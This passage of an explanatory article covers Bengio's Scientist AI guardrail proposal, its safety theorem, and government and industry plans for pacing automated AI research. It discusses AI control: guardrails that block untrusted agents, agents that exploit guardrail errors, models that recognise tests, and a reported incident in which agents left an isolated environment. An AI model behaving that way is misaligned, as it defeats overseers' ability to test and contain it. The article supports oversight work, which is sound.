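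The developers would label the data to separate claims from facts. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn only that a person wrote this, and it would have to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why they wrote it. They would label a small share of the data as fact, such as mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs. The labels would teach the predictor to distinguish questions about what people say from questions about what is true.

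The developers would also never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match to be right. Training would therefore use only a fixed set of past data, with no reinforcement learning from future events. Bengio once showed a slide that said only "Reinforcement learning is evil" to a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers.

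In AI research, the predictor could first serve as a guardrail. For example, before an untrusted agent changed training code, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the change if the risk was too high. Because the predictor has no stake in the outcome, it should have no reason to hide the risks of the agent's changes.

LawZero published the mathematical case in July 2026, as it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the risk of harm from deploying it, even behind its guardrail, exceeds a set threshold. They prove that, under their assumptions,

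probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group that scores about equally well on the training objective, before training favours some over others.
- C is the most that training can multiply that share.

For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would offer no protection.

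Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the guarantee depends on these two numbers, and nobody has measured either in a full-scale system. The result also assumes that nobody has skewed the data or the predictor's starting assumptions towards harmful outcomes.

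The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The last gap matters most for automated research, because an AI researcher has to choose and run experiments. In the interview, Bengio said the same mathematics could extend to an agent trained together with its guardrail, so that it does not learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The 2026 paper does not establish this, so it makes a better case for using Scientist AI to check automated research than for letting it do the research.

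Bengio's request is also in tension with his own plans in practice. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label the data for an early version, with some human oversight, and Bengio said that this was the plan. Labelling data is a much smaller role than designing algorithms, and people can inspect samples of the work, but an untrusted model would still be helping to build the system meant to replace it.

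### Whether it will arrive in time

In April, Wiblin raised the concern with Bengio that Scientist AI might come too late to matter. AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Bengio expected LawZero to receive hundreds of millions soon, mainly from governments, and thought this would be enough to show that the idea works. He described several stages of development that would offer different levels of protection.

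| Version | Purpose | Does the guarantee apply? | Bengio's estimate of time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model with further training | Early guardrail | No | Could come quickly, depending on staff and engineering |
| Small model, trained from scratch | Test of honesty and ability | Only if it meets all the conditions | Within reach of a nonprofit |
| Full-scale predictor, trained from scratch | Strong guardrail and source of honest answers | Yes, if it meets all the conditions | Billions of dollars |
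| Full-scale agent | Could carry out research itself | Not under the 2026 paper | Probably years |

OpenAI's deadline for an automated AI researcher fell less than two years after the interview. Bengio estimated that an agent that could replace such a system might not be ready by then. LawZero has also not yet finished the basic recipe. The 2026 paper sets out what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a complete method.

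Wiblin raised another argument for improving current systems instead. If the chance of disaster is 50% and fixing the worst problems would cut it to 10%, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect design could then remove only the last 10. Bengio replied that developers should do both, since work on Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. The argument also depends on fixes to current systems working that well, which he doubts.

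He believes that Scientist AI could be more capable than today's models because it would reason more carefully, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies that agreed would presumably already be investing in the idea. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too busy competing to pay much attention to a new approach. His claim will also be difficult to prove. LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tested did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training has reduced a model's real abilities.

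Bengio wants a plan that gives an "anytime answer", so that LawZero would have something useful to offer whenever time ran out. An early guardrail could reduce the risk from existing agents while work continued on a safer one. But LawZero would probably make that guardrail by retraining an existing model, and the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch.

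## What he wants governments to do before progress accelerates

Bengio estimates that an AI researcher that people could trust may be years away, so he also wants governments to give society more time to prepare. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that society "needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place" and called for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

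Legislators usually act after a technology has done visible harm. This works, though slowly, when the technology changes little before the law passes. If automated research compressed years of progress into months, legislators would write rules for systems several generations out of date. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence of risk appears.

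Speed matters most where defences depend on physical work. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, ship and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both move at the speed of AI, though slow decisions inside organisations would still hold defenders back. Yet Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* reported that, before a February 2026 summit in India, Bengio said language models had become useful to hackers far faster than anyone had learned to detect and block such use. He said this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

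### Seventeen months beside real schedules

Two real schedules illustrate the problem. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

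Now suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI took over all AI research on 1 January 2027 and that the 17-month calculation held exactly.

| Date | What happens | Speed of software progress, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Full automation begins (hypothetical) | 1 |
| Late November 2027 | Guterres's deadline for a framework | More than 2 times |
| January 2028 | Earliest start of the Illinois audits | Almost 3 times |
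| June 2028 | The 17 months end | More than 10 times |

Full automation has not begun, and the last months of the calculation are the least certain. If automation began in mid-2028 instead, the audits would already have started, and so would the UN framework if countries met the deadline. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on the starting date, which nobody knows.

Existing rules could also become too slow. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If AI advanced ten times faster than it does now, it would make as much progress in 15 days as it now makes in five months.

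### Finding out what happens inside the companies

Developers use new models internally first, so they could automate much of their research before any outsider noticed. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which measurements the company must report. They cite the California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose what to measure and the results are hard to compare.

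The paper's first priority is to make this work visible. It proposes that governments consider requiring standard reports, to themselves and to outside auditors, on three matters:

- **Whether an explosion is likely.** Companies would report how far chips, data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation hold up their progress. They would also report how they divide research spending among human staff, experiments and running AI researchers.
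- **Whether one has started.** The indicators would include the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.
- **Whether people still have control.** Companies would describe how they decide to widen a model's internal use, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

Governments could go beyond reports by requiring independent evaluators to test a model before internal deployment, or by placing auditors permanently inside some companies. Comparable US regulators include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

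METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal this way, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic decided what to redact. A legal duty would at least stop the company from deciding what a regulator sees. It would not stop models from recognizing when they are being tested, so auditors who watch how a company uses a model every day may learn more than those who test it once.

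Chan and colleagues would accept either government bodies or accredited private auditors, but do not settle who would choose or pay the private ones. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the world needs "true scientific independence from the companies". In November he was still criticising the lack of independent oversight and said humanity had become a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

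### Ways to slow or stop the work

The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could let a company continue only if it met conditions such as robust monitoring of its automated research or consultation outside the company. They could also limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit" in their summary of the paper.

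Regulators can't enforce a speed limit without a way to measure how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's tests had stopped registering further improvement by August 2026, and a regulator who relied on such tests would see no acceleration however fast the models improved. The paper acknowledges that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is tricky. The speed limit depends on the first priority more than anything else in the second does.

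Pausing a specific workload looks more practical. Automated research runs in data centres, so governments could work with data centre operators on procedures for halting one set of experiments while other work continues. Bengio has been involved with this proposal for longer than most of his co-authors. He helped write *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the paper cites for it. He also helped write *Frontier AI auditing* (2026), which the paper cites for embedded auditors.

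Some evaluations and research would have to take place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. This would make it harder for anyone to steal a model and for a model to escape. However, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident also started in an environment that the company intended to be isolated, so inspectors would have to check that the isolation works.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism for stopping research to slow every company except one it preferred. They ask policymakers to weigh this risk against the danger of an unchecked intelligence explosion, but do not design a safeguard against such favouritism. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a time limit on each pause would help, although appeals take time and a government using an emergency power needs to act quickly.

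The paper also recommends that governments influence what AI is used for. If companies give too little attention to safety research or treatments for rare and neglected diseases, governments could support this work with tax incentives, computing time, prizes or promises to buy a successful product.

### Emergency plans and checks on power

The third priority is to prepare society in case an explosion happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, and would learn to use AI safely in their own work so they could respond faster. They would also fund medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks.

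Much of the rest concerns power. Existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else, and an intelligence explosion could give someone that ability. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who had automated the work of officials and soldiers would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

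To guard against this, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require AI systems to follow the law, publish key information about the systems they use, and buy AI tools that strengthen legislatures and courts as well as the executive. They also suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to capable AI so that they can detect and contest abuses. They propose that countries share information about incidents, hold war games and state clearly whether they would try to deter one another from scaling up automated research. These measures take years to set up, and a government that already had a decisive advantage would have little reason to start.

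Bengio has put growing emphasis on the same danger. He told Italy's public broadcaster, Rai, that he worried most about AI in the hands of "increasingly powerful governments that could destroy democracies" (*AI: Evolution Out of Control?*, 2026). But three months later, after the Hugging Face incident, he described in the AFP interview AI agents acting on their own as the central threat. At the Security Council he listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control together. He may also worry most about an outcome without thinking it the most likely.

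Having fewer developers under closer supervision could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but the risk of concentrated power is a reason to spread capability and authority more widely. Bengio tries to address both risks by proposing that the supervision be international. He objects to a small group in a handful of countries making decisions about a technology that affects everyone, and he has discussed partnerships among middle powers such as Canada and Germany as a way to avoid domination. The Canadian and German governments jointly gave LawZero C$300 million in September 2026, The Korea Times reported. The grant gives them a part in building safer AI, but no say over what American and Chinese companies do.

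### What he demands in his own name

The joint paper mostly lists measures that policymakers "should consider", which leaves room for its authors, some of whom work for companies, to disagree about which to adopt. Bengio was far more direct in his speech at the UN Security Council, where he said that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.

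He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Insurers can charge reckless developers more, which would give companies a financial reason to be careful. Insurance suits harms that insurers can price and pay for, such as an attack on a bank. No insurer could pay for the extreme outcomes Bengio fears most, and there are no past losses on which to base a premium.

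The most demanding part is requiring proof that a system is safe to *train*. Unlike a finished medicine, a model that doesn't exist yet can't be tested, so the proof would have to come from the training method, as it would in Scientist AI. Read strictly, the rule would stop frontier training until someone could supply such a proof. Bengio might accept that, since he has signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

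Another of those letters, from October 2026, calls for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems, which governments could set up much sooner (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader "technology stability board" that would also regulate model testing and release.

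In the AFP interview, Bengio compared the challenge to nuclear weapons. He made the same comparison less encouragingly in his October letter to researchers in the industry. In 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. The world survived those 22 years, but Bengio argues that automated AI research may leave much less time.

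His view of the politics has shifted too. In mid-September, shortly after *TIME* published his article *AI Is at a Turning Point*, he thought regulation might also be close to a turning point, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). His reasons were recent safety incidents, warnings from industry insiders and growing public concern. In October Bengio wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, "even while the companies ask for it". In late November he told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the race was still on.

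### The industry's proposals for pacing

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This work would create the means to slow down without deciding when to use them, which is close to the joint paper's second priority. Bengio, who does not work for an AI company, wants developers to slow down now.

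Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

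The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop. Suppose each of the nine doublings in the 17-month calculation counted as a much stronger model, and all research stopped during the waits. Eight waits of two to three months would add 16 to 24 months, for a total of 33 to 41. At a constant pace the nine doublings would take 40.5 months, so three-month waits would cancel out the time saved by acceleration. The real delay would be shorter, because older models would keep working during the waits. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, unless the law defined "much stronger" carefully.

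For Bengio, though, time is only part of the problem. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its developer may know little more about its honesty after 90 days of tests than before. Amodei's plan shares much with what Bengio asks of governments, including outside scrutiny and the power to say no, but Bengio would require much stronger evidence.

Bengio is also wary of the people proposing it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the same Security Council meeting, and Bengio wrote afterwards that they had given speeches very similar to his own but had not done enough to address the risks. He told the Council that the companies say they would slow down if they could, but that they are able to.

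David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Chan and colleagues would reduce this risk by applying the strictest duties only to companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of capability, which would spare most small developers, though they accept that the threshold involves difficult trade-offs. Bengio's own proposals also carry this risk, since a licence that required proof of safety would favour designs like LawZero's. LawZero has no shareholders to profit from this, but regulators should still not rely on it to define what counts as proof.

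Delay could also do harm. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and people who might have lived would die waiting for them. Bengio has said that it may be worth waiting a bit longer for a cure for cancer. That description fits a 90-day wait but not a licence that nobody could obtain for ten years, and he has not said how long a delay he would accept.

American companies argue that they can't slow down, because a Chinese lead in self-improving AI would be an unacceptable threat. Bengio rejects this argument because he thinks neither country, and none of the companies, is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, building it first would not provide protection. But someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small and the risk from a Chinese lead is large could reasonably disagree.

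How long a country can slow down alone depends on its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. One wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead, and two would use it up. A longer slowdown would need an agreement and a way to check that each side was keeping it, which is why Chan and colleagues ask governments to fund verification research before any agreement exists.

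So far governments have agreed on little. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it.
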